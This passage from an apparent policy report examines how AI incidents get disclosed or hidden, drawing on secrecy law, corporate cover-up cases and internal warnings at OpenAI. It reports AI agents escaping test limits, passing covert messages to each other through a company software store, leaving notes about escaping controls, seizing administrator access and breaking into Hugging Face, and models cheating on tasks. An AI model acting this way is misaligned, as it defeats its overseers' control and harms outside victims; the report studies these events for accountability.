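Nobody knows how far the courts would let the government enforce the Atomic Energy Act's secrecy rules against private authors. In 1979 a federal judge stopped *The Progressive*, a magazine, from printing an article on the hydrogen bomb that a writer had compiled from unclassified sources and interviews. Six months later a newspaper printed similar information and the government dropped the case, so no higher court ruled on it. The Act doesn't cover encryption or ordinary hacking.

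A 1951 law lets the US government keep inventions secret, including those funded entirely with private money. When someone applies for a patent on a sensitive invention, an agency can have the patent office order the applicant not to disclose it. Each order lasts up to a year, and agencies can renew it. About 6,000 were in force in the early 2020s. A developer can avoid this law by not applying for a patent, and a report that a model broke into somebody's server isn't patentable anyway.

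Contracts can impose secrecy that the government couldn't impose by order. They can give an agency rights to a company's results or let it review papers before publication. Developers have a financial reason to sign. In 2025 the Defense Department awarded Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. Outside experts may also have to promise secrecy to get a briefing, as seems to have happened to the cryptographers Soghoian describes.

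An informal request needs no law. The company may refuse, but a developer waiting for officials to approve its next model has a good reason to agree to a pause. VandeHei reports that the NSA examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knew, and that the administration has rejected or pulled back several. He compares this to "a secret regulatory regime". A request also comes with fewer protections than a classification order, because no official has to identify the damage that disclosure would cause and the silence has no set end date.

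### The NSA and the professors

The NSA had a similar fight with academics nearly fifty years earlier, when university researchers began publishing work on encryption, a field the agency had long nearly monopolized. In July 1977, NSA employee Joseph Meyer wrote to the IEEE, an engineers' association, warning that international conferences on encryption might violate weapons export laws. He wrote as a private citizen, and Senate investigators later found no evidence that the agency had told him to do it.

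The letter still made researchers and their universities cautious for a while. Three MIT researchers stopped mailing out their paper on RSA, which became one of the world's most common encryption methods, until the university's lawyers were satisfied. At a conference that October, Martin Hellman of Stanford presented papers for two of his students because Stanford's lawyers thought the university could more easily defend a professor in court.

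In 1978 the US government imposed invention secrecy orders on two private applicants: George Davida, a computer scientist in Wisconsin, and a group in Seattle that had designed a device for scrambling voice calls. It withdrew both orders within months, after bad publicity. In 1980 Leonard Adleman, a co-inventor of RSA encryption, learned that the NSA wanted to fund part of his research in place of the National Science Foundation. He objected, partly because he worried about the conditions the agency would attach.

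The NSA's director, Bobby Inman, wanted a law that would let the agency review papers, but he settled for a compromise. The American Council on Education, which represents universities, brought academics and the NSA together in a study group. In 1981 the group recommended that authors voluntarily send papers on encryption to the NSA before publishing them. The agency could ask for changes, but authors could refuse. Davida, a member of the group, dissented, arguing that such restraints were unnecessary and would damage research. Some authors submitted papers, and the agency objected to few of them. The practice gradually faded.

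The 1981 arrangement covered finished papers and left researchers free to work on whatever they liked, whereas the NSA reportedly asked AI companies to stop the work itself. The earlier arrangement was also public, including Davida's dissent, while the proposals of 2026 came out through unnamed sources. Tenured professors could ignore the NSA more easily than companies that sell to the government and need its goodwill. The agency also has a better chance of getting everyone to agree than it had in 1981, because it needs to persuade only a few leading developers rather than a scattered profession.

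Inman was right that public research would help foreign governments and criminals hide their messages. That research also produced the encryption that made online banking and shopping possible, a benefit hardly anyone was considering in 1977. If the NSA had won, online banking and shopping would probably have arrived later.

### Separating the method from the event

An incident report can describe what happened without explaining how to do it again. Suppose a model in a hacking test escapes onto the internet and shuts down a water company's computers through a previously unknown flaw. The report could give the date, the developer, the damage, how long the staff took to notice and when they told the water company. None of this would help an attacker much, but the flaw and the commands that exploited it would, so they should stay secret at least until the water company and others with the same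 equipment have fixed the flaw.

It is harder to decide whether to publish some details. Naming the water company could attract other attackers before it has finished its repairs, and describing which monitoring tool failed might help someone evade that tool elsewhere. Both reasons for secrecy no longer apply once the company has fixed the problem, so a report could omit these details now and give a date for reconsidering them.

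Simply knowing that something is possible can also be a valuable clue. In August 1945, days after the atomic bombings of Japan, the US government published a long general account of how it had built the bomb, partly to show scientists what they could discuss and what they still had to keep secret. There was no point in hiding that such a bomb would work, because the bombing of Hiroshima had already shown it.

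Encryption is an unusually difficult case because announcing that a weakness exists gives away part of the method. Officials still tried to confirm a weakness without revealing how it worked. Ollie Whitehouse, the chief technology officer of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, confirmed that the discovery was new and valid but wouldn't name the algorithms or say whether the threat involved quantum computers (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*). Most incidents are much easier to announce without giving away sensitive details. After the summer of 2026, for example, a foreign spy would learn very little from hearing that another model had broken out of a test.

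Anthropic and OpenAI also withheld the exact dates they found the weaknesses. The dates might help a rival work out which model found them and how quickly such models are improving. But they would also show how long the companies and the government waited before warning the public, so the security reason for withholding the dates deserves more scrutiny than the reason for withholding the mathematics.

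### Secrecy as a shelter from embarrassment

In 1948 an Air Force bomber testing secret electronic equipment crashed in Georgia and killed nine people. The widows of three civilians aboard sued and asked for the accident report. The Air Force refused, saying its release would endanger national security. In *United States v. Reynolds* (1953), the Supreme Court sided with the Air Force without reading the report. When the report became public about half a century later, it described an engine fire and maintenance failures and contained little about the equipment. The families tried to reopen the case, but an appeals court ruled in 2005 that the Air Force had not committed fraud, because even innocuous details might have seemed useful to an enemy at the time.

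Executive Order 13526 forbids officials from classifying information to conceal violations of law, inefficiency or administrative error, to restrain competition, or to prevent embarrassment to a person, organization or agency. "Organization" seems to include AI companies. The order also tells officials not to classify information when they have significant doubt about the need to do so.

The ban is hard to enforce because almost any embarrassing report contains something sensitive, and the official who classifies it rarely has to prove a motive. People with authorized access can challenge a classification, but those with the most reason to object usually don't know the document exists. As solicitor general, Erwin Griswold had argued for stopping publication of the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War. He wrote in 1989 that classifiers were mainly worried about embarrassing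 the government. The order governs only classification, so its ban doesn't apply when an official asks a company to keep quiet.

A company might welcome the request. In the earlier model of whether to hide or disclose, secrecy lowers the chance of exposure. It also lowers the cover-up penalty, since a company that gets caught can say it was helping to protect the country. If disclosure would cost $200 million with no benefit, and the penalty falls from $300 million to $50 million, a selfish company would hide an incident unless it thought the chance of exposure was above 80%, up from 40%. Securities rules also let a company delay reporting a serious cyberattack to investors if the attorney general finds that disclosure would threaten national security.

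Government secrecy can even end a lawsuit. In 2010 a federal appeals court dismissed a suit by men who alleged that Jeppesen Dataplan, a Boeing subsidiary, had helped the CIA fly them to places where interrogators tortured them. The government had argued that any trial would risk exposing state secrets, and the court agreed by six votes to five. Only the government can claim the state secrets privilege, so an AI company would need officials to claim it. They would be most likely to do so if the incident also embarrassed them, for example because they had approved the model involved.

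The cryptography dispute is weak evidence that companies want this kind of protection. The weaknesses were in other people's mathematics, and finding them made the developers look capable. The developers also lost research time during the pause, and the proposed clearance rules could force them to exclude foreign employees from important work. A classified break-in by a company's own model would be a better test, but outsiders might never learn of it.

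### Who would still find out

Congress would probably have the best chance of learning about a classified AI incident. Federal law requires the president to keep the two intelligence committees "fully and currently informed" about intelligence activities. That would include the NSA using a developer's discovery to break foreign codes. It might not include an accident at a private company, even if the NSA knew about it, so the committees might learn of the accident only if they knew enough to ask. Members don't need security clearances to see classified information, but most of their staff do. Members can't freely discuss what they learn, but the Constitution protects them from prosecution for what they say in Congress. Senator Mike Gravel relied on this protection in 1971 when he read from the Pentagon Papers at a subcommittee meeting, though few members have followed his example.

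Judges learn of a concealed incident only if someone brings a case. A journalist can sue for government records under the Freedom of Information Act, and the judge may inspect classified documents in private, but courts usually accept an agency's prediction of the damage that release would cause. An injured company could sue the developer, but it would first have to know whom to sue, and the government might then claim the state secrets privilege, as it did against the widows in United States v. Reynolds.

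Close allies may learn about secret incidents through their intelligence services. Whitehouse said his agency had learned of the encryption discovery from its American partner through classified channels. When journalists asked who had made the discovery and why the details were secret, he referred them to the NSA. Britain can also learn about some incidents directly, because its AI Security Institute tests frontier models. Governments outside the closest intelligence partnerships have less access, even when the victims are their own citizens. If the US government had classified what OpenAI's agents did on the German wiki and the Polish workers' pages, the German and Polish governments might not have learned about it. State and European incident-reporting laws may give some officials another way to find out.

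Secrecy could keep victims from learning that they were harmed. American intelligence agencies have a formal duty to warn people about threats of murder, serious injury or kidnapping, with some exceptions, but the duty doesn't cover stolen data or a compromised server. An agency could tell a victim to change its passwords without revealing anything about the attack method or the AI model involved. Hugging Face would have needed little more than that to replace its credentials in July 2026, but it would have needed to know that OpenAI was involved to ask it for compensation.

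## What disclosure and concealment have cost companies

In the model of a selfish developer's choice, disclosing an incident cost $200 million (D), and getting caught hiding it added a penalty of $300 million (P). These figures were invented, and the AI incidents of 2026 are too recent to provide real ones. Better evidence comes from a robotaxi company, some hospitals and two decades of customer data thefts.

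### After the announcements of 2026

By August 3, thirteen days after OpenAI admitted that its models had broken into Hugging Face, fifteen Republican state attorneys general had told the company to preserve its records (Mack, 2026, *GOP AGs warn OpenAI's Altman to preserve records*). Their demand covered any notes that an agent had left "for future versions of itself" about escaping OpenAI's controls (Stan, 2026, *15 states put OpenAI on notice over the Hugging Face hack*). They also told OpenAI to stop the tests that had led to the break-in until it could show that it could run them responsibly. On August 24, Alabama followed up with a subpoena for all potentially relevant documents to determine whether OpenAI broke the state's consumer protection laws (Alabama Attorney General's Office, 2026, *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman*).

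Florida tried to use OpenAI's own statements against it. On September 28, its attorney general, James Uthmeier, asked a court to halt the company's development of new models (Walker and Lotz, 2026, *Florida asks for order to halt ChatGPT development*). He says OpenAI has admitted that it can't regulate its own technology (Perry, 2026, *Florida AG files to block ChatGPT development and place restrictions on OpenAI*).

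Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology sued OpenAI the next day. The suit relies on California's Unfair Competition Law, which lets private plaintiffs win court orders but not damages, so a loss would mainly restrict OpenAI's work. Lotz reports the allegation that OpenAI's staff caused the break-in "either with actual knowledge or in willful blindness". Willful blindness would cover a company that had deliberately avoided finding out.

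On October 14 eight states filed separate suits accusing OpenAI of misleading consumers about safety, especially the safety of children. They want civil penalties and orders that could halt advanced testing, according to Zweifel-Keegan's *A view from DC*. Arizona also alleges that OpenAI failed to secure its test systems and hid the resulting hacking incidents from consumers. OpenAI had announced the worst of those incidents a day after tracing it, which should help its defense, but Arizona still accuses it of concealment. The same day, the Federal Trade Commission reportedly sent demands of more than 50 pages each, covering security incidents among other things, to OpenAI and Anthropic, the two developers that had published the most about their incidents.

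Much of this would probably have happened without OpenAI's candor. Stan (2026) reported in *42 state AGs probe OpenAI days after IPO filing* that a coalition of 42 attorneys general was already investigating the company in June over user safety, data practices and child protection. Florida had also sued that month. Hugging Face had gone to the police and had evidence pointing to OpenAI. At least one law added no further consequences, because California officials said the incident fell below the threshold for mandatory reports to the state, according to GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*.

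Lost customers are harder to count, and nobody seems to have published a figure for business lost over the break-ins. Large customers often sign contracts for a year or more, so some losses may not have happened yet.

Google kept quiet for about seven weeks, until it had to confirm a newspaper's story, but the share price of its parent company, Alphabet, is poor evidence of whether the silence cost it money. *Google's Gemini AI Hack Leaves GOOG Shares Unmoved* (Holloway, 2026) reported no reaction, but the news broke on a Friday and Holloway wrote on the Saturday, so the report can reflect at most one day of trading. Alphabet is also worth trillions of dollars, so a $500 million loss should move its shares by a few hundredths of a percent at most, and they often move by 1% in a day for unrelated reasons. The lack of a visible drop suggests that investors didn't expect a disaster, but a penalty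 of $300 million would look the same as no penalty.

### When investors have a right to know

American securities law doesn't require a listed company to publish all its bad news. The main test is whether the information is material, meaning that a reasonable investor would very likely consider it important. For something uncertain, such as a possible lawsuit, courts consider both how likely it is and how much it would cost. The Supreme Court held in 2024, in *Macquarie Infrastructure v. Moab Partners*, that even when information is material, silence alone doesn't violate the main rule against misleading investors. The company must also have said something that the omission made misleading.

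In March 2018 Google found a flaw in Google+, its social network, that had exposed private profile data of up to 500,000 users to outside app developers, though it found no evidence that anyone had misused the data. An internal memo warned that disclosure would attract regulators and invite comparisons with Facebook's Cambridge Analytica scandal, and Google fixed the flaw without announcing it. The Wall Street Journal revealed the flaw that October. In the meantime Google's parent company, Alphabet, had told investors that the risks it faced hadn't materially changed, and a federal appeals court ruled in 2021 that this could have misled them. Alphabet settled with the investors for $350 million in 2024 without admitting wrongdoing, having already settled with Google+ users for $7.5 million.

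A listed company must report a material cybersecurity incident on a public Form 8-K within four business days of deciding that the incident is material, and may not unreasonably delay that decision. In *Governing AI Through SEC Disclosure*, Strauss, O'Reilly and colleagues (2025) use this rule as a precedent for adding AI-specific risks to companies' existing filings.

The rule concerns a company's own computer systems, so it fits poorly when a company's model attacks someone else's. If OpenAI had been a listed company in July 2026, the damage to Hugging Face might not have triggered it. But Sabin (2026) reported in *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI's agents also broke into OpenAI's own systems, where they read 956 stored secrets and gained administrator-level control of part of its cloud systems. A listed company would have had to report that intrusion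 if it was material.

The attorney general can delay such a report for up to 30 days to protect national security or public safety, and can then extend the delay by up to 30 more. In extraordinary national-security cases, a third delay can add up to 60 days, after which the company needs permission from the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) to delay further. AT&T learned in April 2024 that hackers had taken call records covering nearly all its mobile customers. The Justice Department approved two delays, and the company disclosed the theft in July.

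A stock listing brings much stricter duties. OpenAI had filed confidentially for one by mid-June 2026, and Anthropic's shares were due to start trading on November 19. Before listing, a company can still be liable for fraud when it sells shares privately, but it files no regular public reports. To list, it needs a prospectus, the document offering shares to the public, which has to describe the main risks and any significant lawsuits. If the prospectus leaves out a material fact that the rules required, buyers can sue the company without proving that it meant to deceive them, and can recover up to the whole fall from the offering price. Directors and the banks selling the shares are also liable unless they investigated with reasonable care, so they have reason to ask what happened in testing.

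After the listing, the company must file quarterly and annual reports, which its chief executive must certify. If the company warns in a prospectus or report that its models "could" escape their limits when it knows they already have, the warning may be misleading. The same event may matter more to investors in one company than in another. Three break-ins that did no lasting damage are probably trivial to investors in Alphabet, which earns most of its money from advertising, but they could be material at Anthropic, where people invest partly because of the company's reputation for care.

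### What listed companies have told investors so far

*Are Companies Taking AI Risks Seriously?* (2025) covers more than 30,000 filings from over 7,000 companies. The share of companies mentioning AI risk rose from 4% in 2020 to over 43% in 2024, though many of the passages were generic.

Actual incidents appear far less often. In *The AI incident disclosure shadow*, Chincholikar and Chawla (2026) could match 307 of the 1,389 incidents dated 2019 to 2026 in McGregor's AI Incident Database to 21 US-listed companies. For each matched incident, they searched the company's annual, quarterly and 8-K reports over the following twelve months and recorded the most specific mention.

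A reader could identify only four of the 307 incidents (1.3%) in the filings. For three more, the company reported a related lawsuit or investigation without clearly describing the incident. For another 278, the filings contained only general language about the same kind of technology or harm, and this language matched both the technology and the harm in only 84 cases. The filings contained nothing related to the remaining 22.

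The seven cases mostly involved large financial losses or formal legal trouble. Zillow, a property website, reported about $304 million in charges for closing a business that bought homes at prices set by an algorithm. General Motors reported $478 million for restructuring Cruise, its robotaxi company. By contrast, none of the 57 incidents involving generative AI errors led to a specific disclosure.

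These results are limited evidence about concealment. The database draws on media reports, so every incident in it was already public. Alphabet, Meta, Tesla and Microsoft account for 238 of the 307 incidents, and most incidents were probably too small to matter to investors in companies of that size. Chincholikar and Chawla did not judge whether any company had a duty to disclose. Their search excluded private companies, as well as press releases and company websites, where Anthropic and OpenAI put their 2026 announcements. Some recent incidents had less than a year of subsequent filings to search, but dropping them barely changed the result.

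The study had too few cases to show whether companies report severe incidents more often than mild ones. Companies disclosed the specific incident, or reported legal consequences from it, in two of the 42 severe cases and four of the 215 mildest. The study would have had only about a one-in-four chance of detecting a threefold difference.

The study is mildly reassuring for a developer considering what disclosure might cost, because hardly any of these public incidents were expensive enough to appear in company accounts. The most expensive one was also a failure to disclose.

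### Cruise and the twenty feet

On October 2, 2023, a car driven by a human in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi. The robotaxi hit her, stopped, and then tried to pull over with her underneath, dragging her about 20 feet. She survived with serious injuries.

Cruise told reporters about the other driver and the first impact but not about the dragging. By the time its staff met regulators the next day, more than 100 employees knew about the dragging. The staff planned to play a video of the whole event rather than describe it. According to an investigation by a law firm that Cruise hired, poor internet connections probably kept some officials from seeing the dragging clearly, and nobody from Cruise mentioned it.

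California's Department of Motor Vehicles said it learned of the dragging from another agency. On October 24 it suspended Cruise's permits to run driverless cars, partly because Cruise had misrepresented the safety of its vehicles. Cruise soon stopped running driverless cars nationwide. Within two months its chief executive had resigned, and the company had dismissed nine other senior people and laid off about a quarter of its staff.

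Cruise's fines were small compared with the more than $10 billion that General Motors had spent on the robotaxi business. Cruise paid $1.5 million to the federal road safety agency and $112,500 to a California regulator. In November 2024 it admitted filing a false report to influence a federal investigation and agreed to pay a $500,000 criminal fine. It also reportedly paid the injured woman between $8 million and $12 million. General Motors stopped funding the business a month after the criminal settlement.

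A few evasive meetings were only part of the cause of all that. Regulators were already worried about Cruise's cars, which had blocked emergency vehicles, and the business was losing huge sums. An honest account on October 3 might still have led to a suspension, but Cruise would have kept more of the regulators' trust. It needed that trust more than most companies do because it couldn't operate without their permission. AI developers don't yet need a license to train or test models. If Florida or one of the eight states won an order halting OpenAI's tests, OpenAI's position would be much closer to Cruise's.

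### Uber's year of silence

In November 2016 two hackers told Uber that they had taken data on its customers and drivers. The data covered 57 million people and included the license numbers of about 600,000 American drivers. The Federal Trade Commission was already investigating Uber over an earlier breach, and Uber's head of security, Joe Sullivan, had testified to the agency ten days before. Uber paid the hackers $100,000 through its program for rewarding researchers who report flaws, and had them sign agreements falsely stating that they had taken no data.

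A year later, Uber's new chief executive, Dara Khosrowshahi, announced the breach and fired Sullivan. In 2018 Uber paid $148 million to settle with all fifty states and the District of Columbia. British and Dutch regulators fined the company roughly $1 million in total. In 2022 a jury convicted Sullivan of obstructing the federal investigation and concealing a crime. He received three years' probation and a $50,000 fine.

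Settlements by companies that didn't hide their breaches suggest how much of Uber's $148 million settlement was for the cover-up. Target paid states $18.5 million after hackers stole data from about 40 million payment cards in 2013. Anthem, a health insurer, paid states about $48 million over a breach it announced in 2015, in which hackers took records on nearly 79 million people, including Social Security numbers. Uber lost less sensitive data than Anthem and paid three times as much. But states don't use a fixed formula. Equifax, a credit bureau, paid them $175 million over a 2017 breach that exposed the Social Security numbers of nearly half the country's population. It had taken about six weeks to announce the breach.

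The model leaves out executives' personal risk of prosecution. Uber's shareholders paid the settlement, but Sullivan was convicted and faced prison. An executive deciding whether to hide an incident may give that risk far more weight than a fine on the company.

### Hospitals that admit mistakes

The best-known evidence that candor saves money comes from the University of Michigan's hospitals. In 2001 they began telling patients about medical errors, apologizing and offering compensation when the hospital was at fault. They defended care they considered reasonable. In 2010 Allen Kachalia and colleagues compared the years before and after the program was fully in place.

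| Outcome | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| New claims per 100,000 patient visits, monthly average | 7.03 | 4.52 |
| Lawsuits per 100,000 patient visits, monthly average | 2.13 | 0.75 |
| Median time to resolve a claim | 1.36 years | 0.95 years |

Total liability costs also fell by about 59%. But the study had no control group, and malpractice claims were falling across Michigan in its later years, so the program may have caused only part of the drop. A 2018 study by Kachalia and colleagues did use comparison hospitals to evaluate similar programs in Massachusetts. Some of the participating hospitals had fewer new claims and lower defense costs than expected from the trend, while compensation costs didn't change significantly. Liability trends didn't worsen at any participating hospital. This is a smaller success than Michigan's, but it is still evidence against the theory that apologizing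 leads to ruinous liability.

Most patients injured by negligence never sue, and many don't know that anyone made a mistake. David Studdert and colleagues calculated in 2007 that telling all of these patients about the mistakes would probably increase claims and costs. Michigan's results suggest that the hospitals avoided such an increase partly by paying patients quickly, before they hired lawyers.

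An AI developer could copy part of the hospitals' approach by offering to pay the companies its models broke into. It couldn't settle as easily with everyone else, because a hospital usually deals with one patient in private, whereas OpenAI's announcement reached fifty attorneys general, its competitors and anyone with a grievance about ChatGPT.

### Share prices after data breaches

Economists have measured how investors react to data breaches by comparing a company's share price with the price expected from the wider market's movements. The drops are usually small. In 2006, Alessandro Acquisti and colleagues reported an average loss of about 0.6% on the day a breach was announced. In 2021, Shinichi Kamiya and colleagues reported a loss of about 0.8% over three days when attackers had taken customers' financial information, and no significant loss for other attacks. A 2004 study put the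 loss at 2.1%.

In 2018, Eli Amir, Shai Levi and Tsafrir Livne came closest to measuring the financial penalty for concealment by comparing cyberattacks that companies had disclosed with attacks that companies had withheld and outsiders later revealed. Shares fell about 0.7% in the month of a disclosed attack and about 3.6% in the month when a withheld one came out. Part of the 2.9-percentage-point gap reflects the severity of the attacks, because companies tended to withhold the more severe ones, which would have lowered share prices more even if disclosed.

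Yahoo's case has a similar complication, because the discount its buyer received reflected the breaches as well as the company's silence about them. In 2014, Yahoo's security staff learned that hackers had stolen data from hundreds of millions of accounts, but the company told the public only in September 2016, after agreeing to sell its main business to Verizon for $4.83 billion. Yahoo then revealed an even larger theft from 2013, and Verizon negotiated a price cut of $350 million, or about 7%. The SEC later fined what remained of Yahoo $35 million for misleading investors.

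### How large D and P seem to be

The last column of the table below gives a rough estimate, based on these cases, of the chance of exposure at which hiding and disclosing cost the same, assuming that disclosure brings no benefit. Where the evidence allows more than one estimate of the cost of disclosing, the table gives a range. For share prices, the low figure applies if withheld attacks were no worse than disclosed ones, and the high figure applies if greater severity explains half of the gap.

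| Evidence | Cost if disclosed | Cost if hidden and exposed | Break-even chance of exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uber, state settlements only | $18.5–48 million | $148 million | 13–32% |
| Google+, private settlements only | $7.5 million | $357.5 million | 2% |
| Share prices after cyberattacks | 0.7–2.15% | 3.6% | 19–60% |

The Google+ figure is too low because it leaves out whatever regulators would have done to Google in the spring of 2018. In the other two rows, the cover-up penalty is between two-thirds of the cost of disclosure and seven times that cost. The invented figures, with P at one and a half times D, fall toward the lower end of this range.

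For a break-in like those of 2026, with few victims and little lasting damage, D seems closer to tens of millions of dollars than to $200 million. Most of it would go to lawyers, since even the states' settlements over tens of millions of people's data were often below $50 million. If D is $50 million and P is two to seven times as large, a selfish developer should disclose when it thinks the chance of exposure is above a threshold of about 13% to 33%, depending on P. An order to stop testing could cost far more than any settlement, as Cruise's suspension did. A developer can face such an order whether it confesses or gets caught, but judges and regulators are likely to be harsher with a company that misled them.

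All of these samples leave out the incidents that companies hid successfully. Suppose a hundred companies hide a cyberattack. Ten get caught and lose 3.6% of their value each, while the rest lose nothing. A researcher can study only the ten that were caught, and would conclude that hiding an attack costs five times as much as disclosing it. But the average loss across all hundred companies is 0.36%, about half of what they would have lost by disclosing.

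## Whether alarming findings reach executives and boards

Executives can weigh whether to disclose an incident only if they know about it. Typically an engineer notices something and tells a manager, who tells a safety or security team, which tells executives, who may tell the board. In a hypothetical company where each of these four messages gets through clearly 80% of the time, the board hears about 41% of findings. A second, independent route that worked equally well would raise that to 65%.

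At OpenAI in 2026, some warnings stalled before they reached the leaders who needed them. Others reached executives, who apparently decided that the release schedule mattered more.

### What OpenAI's staff noticed

In its August report, OpenAI didn't say whom the internal team told about the agents' messages and internet access in late May, more than six weeks before the Hugging Face break-in.

OpenAI reported that on-call staff traced the June 27 alert to agents using the company's software store as a message board, and let the hacking test continue. On July 5, after the agents' heavy use had crashed the store, responders found that agents had gained administrator-level control of it. Yet the leaders in charge of that response didn't know the message board existed. According to OpenAI, rebuilding the store wiped the messages as a side effect. Hacking tests resumed on July 7, and agents were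 back on the internet the next day.

The June 27 decision probably looked more reasonable at the time than it does now, because the test was meant to measure hacking and staff would have expected some suspicious network activity. Suppose one such test in a hundred is truly dangerous, and the alarm goes off in 90% of dangerous tests and 30% of harmless ones. After an alarm, the chance of danger is only about 3%. But if a dangerous test would cost the company $20 million, the expected loss is about $600,000, so stopping the test is worthwhile if stopping costs less than that. An employee on call may find it hard to think this way, because stopping will certainly annoy colleagues and the alarm is probably false.

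It may also have been unclear who should handle it. OpenAI wrote that agents' behavior doesn't always fit "traditional safety or security incident categories". A security worker who traces strange traffic to the company's own test may be relieved that no outsider has broken in. A researcher who studies misalignment would probably find the same messages alarming but may not be on call.

OpenAI is almost the only source on who knew what in May and June, and nobody outside the company has checked its account. METR and Redwood Research (2026) sent three people to OpenAI's offices for a total of six days, but they focused mostly on July 7 to 13, and the earlier incidents in training were outside the scope of their investigation.

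### Warnings that executives heard

Months before the break-in, two OpenAI employees emailed top executives to say that the company wasn't properly monitoring its newest models during tests. The New York Times revealed this on September 29, in a story that Business Standard republished as *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security* (2026). Executives replied that the tests had to move as quickly as possible so the models could come out on time. The employees said OpenAI added no security measures afterward.

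OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri responded that the company takes every safety report seriously and has channels for raising concerns, but needs to improve faster (杨, 2026, *消息称 AI 失控前 OpenAI 已接到员工警告，但高层选择无视*, a Chinese summary of the Times story). Employees also told the Times that president Greg Brockman and chief information security officer Dane Stuckey made most day-to-day security decisions, and that chief executive Sam Altman wasn't deeply involved. A warning could therefore reach top executives without reaching Altman.

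These two employees were complaining about the monitoring OpenAI already had, which executives could have checked at the time. That matters because large companies get many internal warnings and reporters look for the ones that came true, so it's easy to blame executives unfairly for ignoring a warning that may have been right only by chance. OpenAI has since said that its new monitoring system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the models breached Hugging Face. The executives' reported answer was about the schedule and didn't dispute that the monitoring was poor.

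In November, Reuters reported much earlier warnings in a story AsiaOne carried as *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years, sources say* (2026). Five people said staff had raised security concerns even before ChatGPT came out in late 2022, and had taken them to top leaders and the board. Staff worried, for example, that anyone with access to OpenAI's code could see the technical details of many projects. Some thought management cared more about keeping up with Google and Anthropic than about security.

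OpenAI's spokesperson, Elana Widmann, told Reuters that the company invests heavily in security and that its recent actions show its security program is working. One source said that in August, after a serious break-in, a senior executive moved a quarter of OpenAI's production engineers to security work.

The warnings Reuters described were mainly about spies and thieves, so they aren't evidence that the board had heard about agents escaping from tests. They do show the limits of better reporting, because the staff who raised these concerns thought little had changed even after the board heard them.

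### Why employees keep bad news to themselves

People are reluctant to deliver bad news even when nobody could blame them for it. In 1970 the psychologists Sidney Rosen and Abraham Tesser described an experiment in which students learned of a phone message for another participant. They were more likely to pass on the whole message if the news was good, and tended to say only that he should call home if it was bad. Rosen and Tesser named this the "MUM effect", for keeping mum about undesirable messages.

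Embarrassment seems to be part of why people hesitate to bring alarming findings to executives. In 1987, Charles Bond and Evan Anderson had volunteers tell a stranger how he had done on an intelligence test. The volunteers hesitated before reporting a bad score only when the stranger could see them. This result gives some support to anonymous reporting, although telling a stranger about a test score is much less frightening than telling an executive that a product is late because it's dangerous.

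Elizabeth Morrison and Frances Milliken argued in 2000 that employees throughout an organization can come to keep their concerns to themselves. Managers who dislike criticism, or who assume that employees are selfish and that management knows best, tend to make decisions without asking employees for their views. Employees then come to believe that speaking up is pointless or risky, and pass this belief on to new colleagues. The paper was theoretical, but in 2003 the two researchers and Patricia Hewlin published interviews with 40 employees, 34 of whom had at some point felt unable to raise an important concern with a boss. They most often feared being seen as troublemakers.

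OpenAI's staff have had some reason to worry that raising concerns with the board could put their jobs at risk. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a researcher, wrote a memo in 2023 calling the company's security "egregiously insufficient" and later shared it with board members. OpenAI fired him in April 2024. He said the company told him the memo was a major reason, but OpenAI said his security concerns did not lead to his departure.

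In October 2026 OpenAI fired three more safety researchers: Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The company said the three had "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information" and that the firings had nothing to do with speaking out (Chan 2026, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*). Korbak, the technical contact for METR's investigation of the break-in, said the company had objected to how he communicated with METR.

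The three then wrote to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies. *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, by Korbak, Wang and Balesni, describes former colleagues as afraid to speak and says OpenAI was still developing its policies for the investigation while conducting it. Outsiders can't tell who is right, because OpenAI hasn't published its evidence. The firings may frighten other employees even if they were justified, since employees who don't know exactly what the three did wrong can't be sure of avoiding it.

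The letter is also evidence in OpenAI's favor. The newly fired employees who wrote it had little reason to flatter the company, but they said that until the firings they could raise safety concerns and disagree openly. That makes it less likely that a general fear of speaking up kept the May and June observations from the leaders who needed them.

Lawyers can make people cautious about writing things down without ordering anyone to stay silent. For about a decade, General Motors sold cars with ignition switches that could shut off the engine and disable the airbags, and the company later accepted claims for 124 deaths. An investigation in 2014 found that news of the problem hadn't reached the most senior executives until shortly before the recall. Some employees had taken no notes at safety meetings because they thought the lawyers didn't want notes, though it was unclear whether any lawyer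 had said so. A company presentation from 2008 listed words to avoid in writing, including "defect", "dangerous" and "Challenger".

### How NASA got used to damaged seals

The space shuttle *Challenger* broke apart in January 1986, killing its crew of seven, because hot gas had burned through rubber seals in one of its booster rockets. Engineers had first found heat damage to such seals in 1981, after the second shuttle flight, and they found more after later flights.

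The sociologist Diane Vaughan argued in her 1996 book *The Challenger Launch Decision* that this could go wrong without anyone breaking a rule. The shuttle's booster seals weren't supposed to burn at all, but each time one did, engineers studied the damage, concluded that there was still a safety margin and recommended flying again. Every safe return made further damage look more acceptable. Vaughan called this "the normalization of deviance".

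The night before the space shuttle Challenger launched, with freezing weather forecast, engineers at the company that made the boosters recommended waiting. NASA managers challenged their evidence, and the company's own managers overruled them. Part of the trouble was that people compared only the flights with damaged seals, which had launched in both warm and cool weather. Including the undamaged flights would have shown that all four of the coolest launches had damaged seals, compared with three of the other twenty. NASA managers who had heard the argument didn't mention it to the officials with the final say.

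OpenAI's researchers were also used to seeing models misbehave. OpenAI calls cheating on tasks "a common problem in training and evaluations" and says it has fixed the vast majority of the tricks it has found. Someone who sees models cheat every week could easily take an agent's note to another agent as one more trick. But the agents' messages went on for weeks rather than years, and there's no sign that OpenAI formally reviewed them and declared them acceptable, as NASA did with the seals.

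Another of Vaughan's ideas, "structural secrecy", fits OpenAI better. People in a large organization work in separate groups and rely on summaries, so they can miss important facts even when nobody is hiding them. The team in May, the on-call staff in June and the leaders in July each had part of the story. Vaughan emphasizes ordinary routine, but the presidential commission that investigated the accident put more weight on NASA's launch schedule and on managers who had failed to pass on the engineers' concerns. OpenAI's executives reportedly cited their own schedule when they answered the two emails.

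### What OpenAI's board said it wasn't told in 2023

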